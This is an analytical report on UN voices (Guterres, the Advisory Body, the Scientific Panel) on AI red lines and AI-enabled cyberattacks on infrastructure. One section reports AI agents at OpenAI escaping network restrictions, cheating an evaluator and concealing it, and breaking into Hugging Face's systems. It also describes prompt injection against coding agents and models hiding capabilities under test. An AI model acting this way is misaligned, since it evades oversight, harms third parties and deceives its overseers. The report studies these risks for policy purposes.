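# The UN Secretary-General and UN expert bodies on AI red lines and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

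## Background: who speaks for the UN on AI, and the existing rule on attacking infrastructure

Since 2023 the United Nations has addressed the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through its Secretary-General, two expert groups and a yearly meeting. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, has warned that AI-enabled cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, hospitals, finance and communications that public services and daily life depend on. In October 2023 he convened a temporary group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body). In August 2025 the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a seat, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) to assess evidence. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly meeting where governments and others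 discuss policy.

In the same years, scientists and campaigners have pressed governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, prohibitions meant to hold without exceptions. A ban on AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure is an obvious candidate. A warning about such attacks from any of the UN's four voices is easy to mistake for support for a ban. So is the UN's existing rule on cyberattacks on infrastructure, which dates from 2015, is non-binding and does not mention AI.

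### What each voice can do

The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer. He can bring threats to peace before the Security Council, publish reports and press governments in speeches, but he cannot make law. A treaty binds the states that join it, certain Security Council decisions bind every member, and most General Assembly resolutions only recommend. A Secretary-General's call for a ban is therefore a request to governments that none of them has yet agreed to.

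The Advisory Body had even less standing. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, so members who worked for a government did not commit it to anything. Its mandate ran for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), was advice to the Secretary-General, but member states took up two of its proposals, a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

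The UN General Assembly established the Scientific Panel in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Each year they must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report and present it at the Global Dialogue. They may also write thematic briefs on topics they choose, and their co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

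The Panel's role is "non-prescriptive". The UN states in its published answers to common questions that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", and the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, told the Assembly in June 2026 that it was independent of companies and governments, "even the UN itself" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). A finding by the Panel is therefore the view of 40 scientists and other experts, not the UN's position. Bengio also described the Panel's July 2026 report as preliminary, with the first full annual report to follow in 2027.

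Governments take part in the Global Dialogue, whose purpose under the resolution is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", with a view to supporting development and closing digital divides. It meets for at most two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The outcome is a summary written by the two Co-Chairs, which does not commit the governments present. A firmer outcome may follow, as the Co-Chairs of the 2027 meeting must seek governments' agreement on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. That review may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The resolution does not contain the words "cyber", "infrastructure" or "red line".

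The Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote. The United States could have called for one, since at the same meeting it did so on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It waited until February 2026 to oppose the Panel in a vote, when the Assembly considered the appointment of the 40 members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 UN members had no recorded position. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected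 to the expert whom Russia had nominated.

The most important limit for cyberattacks is in the resolution's preamble, which says that the resolution and the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue are all "limited to the non-military domain". Negotiators seem to have widened this limit deliberately. The United Nations' third draft applied it only to the resolution itself. The fourth draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) of 17 July, extended it to all the activities of both bodies.

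The resolution doesn't define "military purposes", so it is only partly clear how it applies to cyber operations by states. Both mandates plainly exclude an army unit's use of AI to shut down an enemy's power grid and plainly cover a gang's use of it to hold a hospital to ransom. Much of what governments do falls between these cases, such as when an intelligence agency breaks into a foreign water utility's systems, or a state pays hackers and denies any link to them. The Panel could discuss such operations under a broad reading of its mandate but not under a cautious one. It can probably still assess how well AI systems find and exploit software flaws, since the skill is the same whoever uses it, but probably can't tell armed forces what they may do with that skill.

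### Red lines and three kinds of rule

Advocates use "red line" in a fairly strict sense. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to permit. It treats the two separately. A ban on a use applies to the people who run a system, who may not use it for mass surveillance, for example, even if it is capable of that. A ban on a behaviour requires the developer to show before release that the system will never do the prohibited thing, even when a user tells it to.

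For infrastructure, it helps to sort rules by what they forbid or require. A rule on conduct forbids an act, such as a state knocking out another country's power grid, whatever tool is used. A rule on systems forbids building or releasing AI that has a given ability or behaviour, such as an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) that can break into a grid unaided. A rule on human decision requires that a person, not a machine, make a given kind of choice, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

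Rules on systems and rules on conduct apply to different people at different times. A developer can break a rule on systems before anyone has attacked anything. A soldier who uses hand-written code to bring down a power grid breaks a rule on conduct, even though the attack involved no AI.

Rules requiring human decisions are especially easy to confuse with rules against attacking infrastructure, because some of them also mention infrastructure. The OECD essay lists operating critical infrastructure without human oversight among the uses to prohibit. That concerns a utility letting AI run its own grid, not an attack on someone else's. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), from a non-profit that works on AI governance, covers the two subjects in separate chapters, one on cyber-offensive capabilities and one on autonomous control of infrastructure.

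### The 2015 infrastructure norm

The UN's existing rule on attacking infrastructure comes from another part of the organisation, where diplomats handle international security. From 2004 onwards, the Assembly periodically convened small groups of government experts on information and communications technologies (ICTs). The group that reported in 2015 had experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, and agreed by consensus on eleven norms for how states should behave.

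The norm on attacking critical infrastructure is 13(f) in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Under it, a state "should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity" that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use in serving the public, if that activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law".

The qualifier narrows the norm considerably. Elsewhere in the report, the experts wrote that norms "do not seek to limit or prohibit" what international law otherwise allows. The norm therefore adds no new prohibition. It singles out conduct that is already unlawful and adds some political pressure against it. In wartime, for instance, a cyberattack on a power station that supplies an army might be lawful if it met the legal tests of necessity and proportionality and the attacker properly distinguished military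 targets from civilian ones. The norm would not apply to such an attack. This is easy to miss because the report's summary omits the qualifier and reads like a flat ban.

The experts also offered all eleven norms as "voluntary, non-binding". The 2015 infrastructure norm is a rule on conduct, but it falls short of a red line because states can decline to follow it and it contains an exception.

The norm on attacking infrastructure also addresses only states. Other norms on the list cover criminals indirectly. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, and under norm 13(i) they should "seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious ICT tools and techniques". Norm 13(i) is the closest the list comes to a rule on systems. The 2015 United Nations report does not mention AI, but the wording of the infrastructure norm does not exclude it, and a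 state that attacked a grid with an AI agent would be engaged in "ICT activity".

The Assembly later called by consensus on all member states to be guided by the 2015 report. A further group, with experts from 25 states, reaffirmed the norm in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) and kept its wording, including the qualifier. The group added guidance that each state decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical, and gave examples including health care, energy, water, finance, education, elections and the technical core of the internet. It also encouraged governments to adopt policies and laws that keep their own cyber operations within the norm. The group noted that states might one day want "additional binding obligations, if appropriate", which is the closest the text comes to proposing a treaty.

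A working group open to all member states then continued this work until July 2025. According to a summary by IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the group's final report refers to the need to keep AI systems and their training data secure, and leaves the norms voluntary. The group also agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six rounds of expert groups and two working groups before this permanent forum was created. The forum decides everything by consensus, as its chair explained at a session covered in Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. A single state can therefore block a new rule.

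At the forum's first full meeting, in July 2026, delegations described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for software flaws and lets less skilled attackers do more, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. One of the forum's two working-level groups deals with new technology and critical infrastructure. Both groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. But delegations in July also asked the forum not to duplicate UN talks on the governance of AI. This leaves a gap, because the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue have to exclude military AI, and the forum that can discuss what states do to each other's infrastructure is under pressure to leave AI governance to them.

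### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign behind the best-known text on AI red lines. The text is not a UN document, although its organisers launched it during the General Assembly's session, on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it at the start, and more than 300 had signed by July 2026.

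The Global Call for AI Red Lines is four short paragraphs long. It asks governments for an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The dangers it lists include engineered pandemics, disinformation and mass unemployment, but it does not mention cyberattacks or infrastructure.

The infrastructure example comes from the questions and answers on the Global Call for AI Red Lines' website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. In the July 2026 version, one possible red line reads: "Prohibiting the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure." The organisers add that this includes, at minimum, AI-assisted trickery that lets novices steal passwords on a mass scale; "autonomous full kill-chain attacks" on well-defended infrastructure, in which AI does every step from scouting to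 damage; and AI that finds and exploits unknown flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

The main sentence is a rule on AI systems that forbids only their uncontrolled release. A military that built such an agent, kept it under control and used it against a foreign grid would not obviously break the rule, although the list that follows refers to attacks themselves, which makes the rule's scope less clear. The organisers also write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and they leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Signing the Call therefore does not mean endorsing this example. This matters for the UN because Bengio and Ressa, the Scientific Panel's co-chairs, are both signatories.

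The organisers suggested that the UN's new Scientific Panel publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable, and that its new Global Dialogue collect proposals into an outcome document in Geneva in July 2026. A General Assembly resolution could then invite negotiations by the end of the year, or a group of willing states could start them on its own. Resolution 79/325 allows for such a brief, as long as it is descriptive rather than prescriptive. It provides only for a summary by the Co-Chairs from the Geneva meeting.

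## What the UN's expert bodies have concluded about cyber risk and red lines

Neither the UN's Scientific Panel nor its Advisory Body has recommended a ban on AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. The Advisory Body, which covered AI risk in general in 2024, wanted institutions in place before rules, and the Panel's mandate doesn't allow it to recommend policies. The Panel set out a broad view of cyber risk in a preliminary report in July 2026. Its first thematic brief, published that September, was about a break-in by AI agents rather than red lines.

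### The Advisory Body put institutions first

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, makes seven recommendations, all concerning institutions and shared resources. It proposes a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for AI training data and a small AI office inside the UN. The recommendations would not forbid anything and do not mention cyberattacks.

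The Advisory Body put the panel and the dialogue at the top of its list because it thought governments needed a shared picture of AI before they could agree on how to govern it. AI companies knew far more about their systems than most states did. It modelled the panel on the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assess evidence and leave decisions to governments. The Advisory Body also worried that existing talks left out too many countries, having found that 118 had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Most countries would therefore have had no say in any prohibitions agreed in those forums.

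Some details of the proposals are still relevant to infrastructure. In the dialogue, governments would voluntarily share AI incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond", a description that would fit a serious attack on a power grid. The scientific panel would write extra reports when new risks emerged. However, the AI office was to focus on civilian uses of AI, and the General Assembly later similarly limited the Panel and the Dialogue.

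The five principles in the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 were at least as general. They concern how to govern AI (for example, inclusively, in the public interest and in line with human rights law) and do not name specific uses to forbid. The final report reaffirmed the interim findings on risk and added the seven recommendations.

A red line also needs someone to check that people respect it. The Advisory Body considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it for now, saying it might reconsider "if or when risks become more acute". It accepted that AI might later require "harder functions", including monitoring, verification and enforcement, and pointed to the regimes that limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its recommendations do not include a ban that such an agency could enforce.

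Even these conclusions carry less authority than unanimous ones would. The members called the report a "majority consensus" and did not expect every member to endorse every point. Readers can't tell how many of the 39 members supported a particular sentence, so a government that quotes a sentence in support of a red line is citing the general view of a group of individuals.

### What AI experts worried about in 2024

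The Advisory Body also commissioned a survey of AI experts. Between 13 and 25 May 2024, 348 experts from 68 countries rated, on a five-point scale, their concern that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. Seventy-five per cent were concerned or very concerned about states' use of AI in armed conflict, and 72 per cent about malicious use by non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Only damage to the reliability of information concerned more experts than armed conflict did, at 78 per cent.

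This is weak evidence about attacks on infrastructure. Cyberattacks were not one of the 14 categories. An army's attack on a power grid would count as armed conflict and a criminal gang's as malicious use, but the questionnaire's example of armed conflict was autonomous weapons, and many respondents probably had those in mind. The sample was also not random, because the organisers invited people from the networks of the Advisory Body and the UN's technology envoy, then added others to improve the regional balance. Finally, respondents who worried about a harm did not necessarily want a treaty against it.

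The experts worried least about unintended harms. About four in ten were concerned about AI systems taking unintended actions by themselves, and slightly fewer about unintended interactions between several systems. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI communicated across test runs that should have been separate and broke into another company's systems, without a human directing the steps. The survey covered only the period to late 2025, so the experts weren't strictly wrong, but their ranking is a poor guide to which risks the UN's next group of experts would take up.

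### The Panel's evidence on infrastructure

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) was much more specific about infrastructure in its Preliminary Report, released on 1 July 2026. In section 3.4, on security, the Panel wrote that agentic systems "dramatically expand the range of possible attacks against critical infrastructure". Attackers can use AI agents as tools and can also attack agents that other people use. In documented attacks on widely used coding agents, instructions hidden in material the agent read made it run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. A utility that gives such an agent access to its systems may therefore give attackers a new way in.

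Section 3.4 does not identify who the attackers would be. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel wrote that criminals already use AI to help with cyberattacks and that more advanced systems may let novices do the same. Section 4.2 excludes military uses of AI and autonomous weapons, as the General Assembly's resolution requires. The Panel explained there how the exclusion applies to chemical and biological risks, but not to cyber risks. As with the resolution, it is therefore unclear whether the Panel's finding on infrastructure covers covert operations by states.

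The most detailed evidence is in a box on the "dangerous cybercapabilities" of the most advanced AI, such as the Mythos model from the American company Anthropic. In April 2026, AI developers and large technology and financial companies started using such models to find flaws in widely used software before attackers did. Within weeks, the models had found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. A model also used published flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to write reliable attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine.

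The box also gives two sets of figures that show the speed of change. CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real software, using 1,507 tasks. The leading models of 2026 succeeded on 83.1 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for the previous generation and 22.6 per cent a year earlier. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Panel called this a 1,000 per cent surge, which is too low because 423 is 14 to 21 times the earlier monthly rate.

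These results are strong evidence about one stage of an attack. An agent that does well on CyberGym can exploit a flaw that someone else has already found. A person who wants to cut off a city's electricity also has to get into the utility's network, reach the machines that control the equipment, avoid detection and know which commands will do damage, none of which CyberGym tests. The Firefox figure counts repairs, which are a success for defenders, and it probably reflects how hard Mozilla was looking as well as how good the models were.

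The figures could also understate the danger. The Scientific Panel warned in section 2.1 that models can sometimes recognise a test and may hide what they can do. A test on which the best score is already 83 per cent also leaves little room to measure further progress. Models have also improved since the spring of 2026. The Panel described older results on AI research tasks as "a floor, not a ceiling", and the same applies to these figures.

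### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

When the Panel presented its report in Geneva in early July, an incident was under way that gave more direct evidence about real attacks than benchmarks do. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between separate runs, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the intrusion. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

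The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released in an unedited version on 21 September. The Panel relied on both companies' disclosures, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It treated the incident as a warning about loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

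In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons. The immediate one was that basic cybersecurity practices had been missing. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. Bengio said all three conditions that researchers had long identified for losing control had now come together in a real system: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

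The Panel wrote that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), a report for the Associated Press, described the brief as a warning of a "slight but real potential" for catastrophic harm, but "slight" is an estimate that the Panel declined to give.

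The incident provides some of the evidence about infrastructure risk that CyberGym does not, because AI agents broke into a real company's systems without a person guiding each step. It does not show that they could shut down a water utility or a hospital, since the victims were two AI companies and the attack began in a programme that was training agents for cybersecurity work.

The incident also shows a limit of rules on conduct. If nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, a ban on attacks would not have changed anyone's decision there. The 2015 infrastructure norm would not have helped either, because it addresses states and intentional damage. A rule on systems could have applied earlier, when OpenAI chose to train such agents in a setting they could escape.

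Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel mistook a company's poor oversight for a technical failure of its model. They think this sidelines corporate liability, a well-tested way of dealing with companies that cause harm. The Panel did name the missing security practices as the immediate lesson, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis, but the emphasis affects which rule makes sense. Liability law might prevent most repeats if the main fault was OpenAI's carelessness. But if ordinary training produces agents that try to break out, careful companies have the same problem, and the case for limits on the systems themselves is stronger.

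The Panel came closest to calling for international action when it suggested that AI safety may now be a matter of "collective security" as well as of how companies are run. At the UN, collective security usually means that states respond together to threats to peace. The Panel gave more practical reasons, that failures can cross borders and that no single country or company sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It then reviewed practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, without recommending any. The examples in the press release are incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, which are all ways to run a risky technology more safely without forbidding it.

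### How close the Panel can come to a red line

The term "red line" does not appear in the body of the Scientific Panel's Preliminary Report. The Panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and endorsing a red line would be prescriptive because it would tell governments that they should forbid something. The Panel therefore can't endorse one however strong the evidence becomes, so readers can't infer its members' views from the lack of an endorsement.

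The Panel can still study whether a ban would work, and has already done so briefly on another subject. In its discussion of chatbots that manipulate or flatter users, it wrote that banning all generative AI for minors "would conflict with beneficial educational and healthcare AI applications" and would not protect adults. It could similarly assess a ban on AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, or on the release of systems that make them possible.

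The Preliminary Report already contains some of the work for such an assessment. The Panel stressed that the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and that protecting critical infrastructure will depend partly on defenders adopting AI. A rule banning AI systems with this ability would take away the tool that helped Mozilla fix 423 bugs in a month.

A rule about release would avoid that problem, and the Panel's evidence gives it some support. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and use it unobserved, and the developer cannot take it back. The Panel warned that open models may reach capabilities that "could threaten national infrastructure if misused", although it also described large benefits from open models, especially for poorer countries. It noted that developers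 had already limited access to their strongest cyber models to selected organisations, though they did so voluntarily. Leading developers also set their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or outside checks.

The hardest part of enforcing a red line is checking AI systems against it. The Panel called verifying that AI systems work as intended an "open challenge" and noted that AI companies largely design their own safety tests. A government that wanted to ban AI systems capable of attacking a power grid would need a reliable way to identify them, and the Panel's evidence suggests that nobody has one yet. The Panel described access to powerful models and the disclosure of software flaws as "increasingly becoming matters of international policy", but did not say what the policy should be.

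The Panel sometimes went beyond description. In section 2.6, on agents, it wrote that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to change so that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". The quoted phrase describes the aim of those changes, although on its own it reads like a very broad rule. The Panel did not define the systems, set a threshold or propose a prohibition. An advocate of red lines could fairly quote the sentence as a sign of how worried the Panel is, but not as an endorsement of red lines. The report represents a "broad consensus" and, like the Advisory Body's report, does not commit every member to every point.

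The co-chairs speak more freely than the Panel can. In the press release for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report (2026), co-chair Ressa said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. Such statements are one person's judgement and the other 39 members have not endorsed them, but readers can easily mistake them for findings, particularly when they appear under the Panel's name.

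Governments could ask the Panel to study the subject further, as it wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Its list of possible future briefs includes the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not cyberattacks or red lines. The brief on governance instruments could come closest to covering them, because the Panel would have to examine whether international prohibitions on technology work.

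## What Guterres has said about cyberattacks and red lines

António Guterres has warned about AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure since July 2023, but he doesn't appear to have asked for a ban on them specifically. He came closest in 2023, when he called on states to put essential infrastructure off-limits to cyberattacks in general. By contrast, he wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons. When he spoke of "red lines" at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, he meant human rights and decisions that people should keep for themselves.

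### The warnings

Guterres gave his earliest and strongest warning about infrastructure at the Security Council's first debate on AI, on 18 July 2023. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said AI-enabled cyberattacks were "already targeting critical infrastructure" and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations, "causing great human suffering". He added that such tools were cheap and easy to obtain, including for criminals and terrorists.

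Guterres gave no example of an AI-enabled attack, so his claim is hard to check. "AI-enabled" could mean anything from a chatbot drafting a fraudulent email to a program that breaks into a network by itself, and in July 2023 ChatGPT was less than eight months old. The Scientific Panel later found that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, which suggests he was right about the trend, but this finding doesn't show how much AI contributed to attacks on infrastructure in 2023.

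In June 2024 the Council held a debate on cybersecurity, only the second time it had focused on the subject. Guterres said that AI was multiplying the threat from cyber operations, according to ABC News' *UN chief warns of perils of 'weaponizing digital technologies'*. His main example was ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's data and demand payment. He called it a huge threat to "the critical infrastructure people depend on" and cited an estimate that victims had paid $1.1 billion in 2023. Ransomware is much older than generative AI, so he was describing AI as one thing worsening an existing problem. He welcomed existing UN efforts to address the threat through talks on how international law applies to states in cyberspace and negotiations on a cybercrime treaty.

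By December 2024 he was talking mostly about weapons. UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* reported him saying that no country should "design, develop, deploy or use" military AI in armed conflict in ways that violate humanitarian and human rights law. He didn't apply this to infrastructure, but it would prohibit an army from using AI to unlawfully cut off a hospital's electricity. It is broader than the 2015 infrastructure norm in that it covers the design of a system as well as its use, but it has much the same gap, because it doesn't prohibit lawful wartime attacks.

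Guterres raised infrastructure again on 24 September 2025, two days after campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Mishra reported in *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* that he named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as one way to weaponise AI, along with AI-enabled targeting and deepfakes. He gave governments four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent global regulation, reliable information and help for poorer countries. A rule against attacking infrastructure could fit under either of the first two, but his specific demands that day were about autonomous and nuclear weapons.

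### The 2023 call to put infrastructure off-limits

Guterres published *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief for member states, two days after the July 2023 speech. In it he called on states to declare the infrastructure behind public services off-limits to malicious cyber activity. This is the closest he has come to proposing a red line on infrastructure.

Guterres's call concerns conduct, so it would cover an attack by an AI agent like any other. It also seems broader than the 2015 infrastructure norm, which covers only attacks that already breach international law, because "off-limits" suggests that attackers must leave the infrastructure alone. However, the word "malicious" could narrow the call, since a government at war would probably describe its own operation against an enemy's grid as legitimate.

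The call was about cyber activity in general, and Guterres addressed AI separately. When he previewed the brief to the Council, he made three recommendations on AI governance, asking states to write national strategies for responsible AI, negotiate norms for military uses, and agree on a framework for using data-driven technology in counter-terrorism. None of them mentions infrastructure. Within a week, he had warned that AI-enabled attacks were hitting infrastructure and had proposed putting infrastructure off-limits, but he did not present the proposal as a response to the warning.

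He could reasonably have thought he didn't need to, because a general prohibition covers AI anyway. But he seems to have dropped the idea in his later speeches on AI. It is absent from his Geneva speech of July 2026 and from the UN's accounts of what he told the Council in December 2024 and September 2025. It is fair to cite the 2023 brief as evidence that he supports an infrastructure red line, but a stretch to cite it as support for a red line on AI.

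### What he wants states to prohibit

Guterres's demand on autonomous weapons shows how specific he is when he wants a prohibition. In July 2023 he asked states to conclude, by 2026, a legally binding agreement banning lethal autonomous weapons systems, meaning weapons that operate without human control and can't be used in line with the laws of war. He repeated the demand in December 2024 and September 2025, and in Geneva in July 2026 he said that international law must ban these "killer robots".

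States have not met the deadline. On 24 November 2026, with five weeks of the year left, Guterres was still urging them to launch negotiations, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He had asked clearly and repeatedly for more than three years, and states had still not formally begun treaty talks. He has made no such request for a ban on AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, so efforts to negotiate one would start from an earlier stage.

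Guterres has asked for agreement on the principle that human control over nuclear weapons is essential and "should never be withdrawn", as he said in 2023. In November 2026 he described linking AI to nuclear command systems as a recipe for catastrophe.

Both demands are mainly about keeping decisions with humans, so neither would do much to protect infrastructure. An officer who ordered an AI-enabled attack on a city's water supply would satisfy a rule that a person must decide. An AI agent that picked its own targets is a harder case, because if it shut down a hospital, patients could die without anyone having chosen to kill them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could in principle cover such an agent, but in Geneva Guterres described machines "selecting and engaging their target and taking a life", which sounds like a description of drones rather than of malicious software in a hospital's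 network.

Guterres may have treated autonomous weapons and cyberattacks differently because talks on them had reached different stages. In 2023 he pointed to guiding principles on autonomous weapons that states could build on, which governments had agreed in 2018 and 2019 under an existing arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. For cyberattacks, states had the 2015 infrastructure norm and a separate working group, and several powerful states had little interest in binding rules. He also told the Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace", which makes any ban on possessing them hard to enforce.

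### "Red lines" in Geneva

Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on 6 July 2026 with four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Including red lines in this list does not by itself show that he had joined the campaign for AI red lines. His passage on the subject, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, is four sentences long. He said that "Human rights are not negotiable" and that AI must never take away people's dignity or entrench discrimination. In high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, he said, "machines can inform, but humans must decide", and humans must answer for the result.

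The part about justice, healthcare and policing is a rule about human decisions, and would stop a court from letting software pass sentence. Hospitals are critical infrastructure, but the rule covers how a hospital treats its patients and would not apply to a gang that encrypts the hospital's records. The part about dignity and discrimination is closer to a rule about systems, but it is too general to test a particular system against.

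The speech does not mention cyberattacks, and it uses "infrastructure" only for data centres and other computing equipment. This is a little surprising, because the Scientific Panel presented its Preliminary Report the same morning, with a warning that AI agents greatly expand the possible attacks on critical infrastructure. Guterres told delegates that the science carried three warnings, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the loss of shared truth.

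The Dialogue's limit to non-military matters doesn't explain the omission. Ransomware attacks by criminals fall well within that limit, and Guterres was willing to go beyond it. After noting that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, he said that "AI does not respect that line" and demanded the ban on autonomous weapons. He could have raised attacks on power grids in the same way. Perhaps he left them out because he had many subjects to cover in a short speech, so the omission is weak evidence about his views. Still, nobody can cite his "red lines" in Geneva as support for a rule on infrastructure.

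The most precise rules in his speech came under the heading of safety and concerned children. He proposed a pledge that no company would deploy an AI system that children can access without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. Companies would also have to stop their systems from generating sexual images of children and ensure that the systems connect a child in crisis to human help. The pledge is voluntary, but it specifies who must do what and when. Guterres has not proposed a similar pledge for infrastructure, but the same model would work there. Companies would commit to testing any AI agent able to break into a power grid, and to submitting it to independent oversight, before releasing it.

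### The turn to common baselines in late 2026

In September 2026 Guterres began to talk more about limiting the most advanced AI systems. At a press conference on 16 September he named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, as Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reported. He also said that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). The Indian Awaaz's *UN chief António Guterres urges global cooperation on AI safety* (2026) presented his remarks as a response to a recent proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that companies and governments coordinate a slowdown. Guterres said that governments had the first responsibility to protect civilians and needed to coordinate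 globally as well as act at home.

Six days later, in his last address to the General Assembly's annual debate, he asked countries to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI". The phrase, which Borenstein quoted, asks countries only to prepare for limits on how fast AI develops, not to impose them. He was blunter in Barbados on 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN hosted with the Barbadian government. He said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", according to the UN's own report, carried by allAfrica (2026). Taken literally, this would require developers to hold back stronger models until safety methods caught up, but he did not say who would decide when that had happened.

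His main proposal that autumn was a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He called for it, with independent oversight, in his General Assembly address (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). In Barbados he asked member states to begin discussions and wanted them to develop the framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that can't do this alone. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other.

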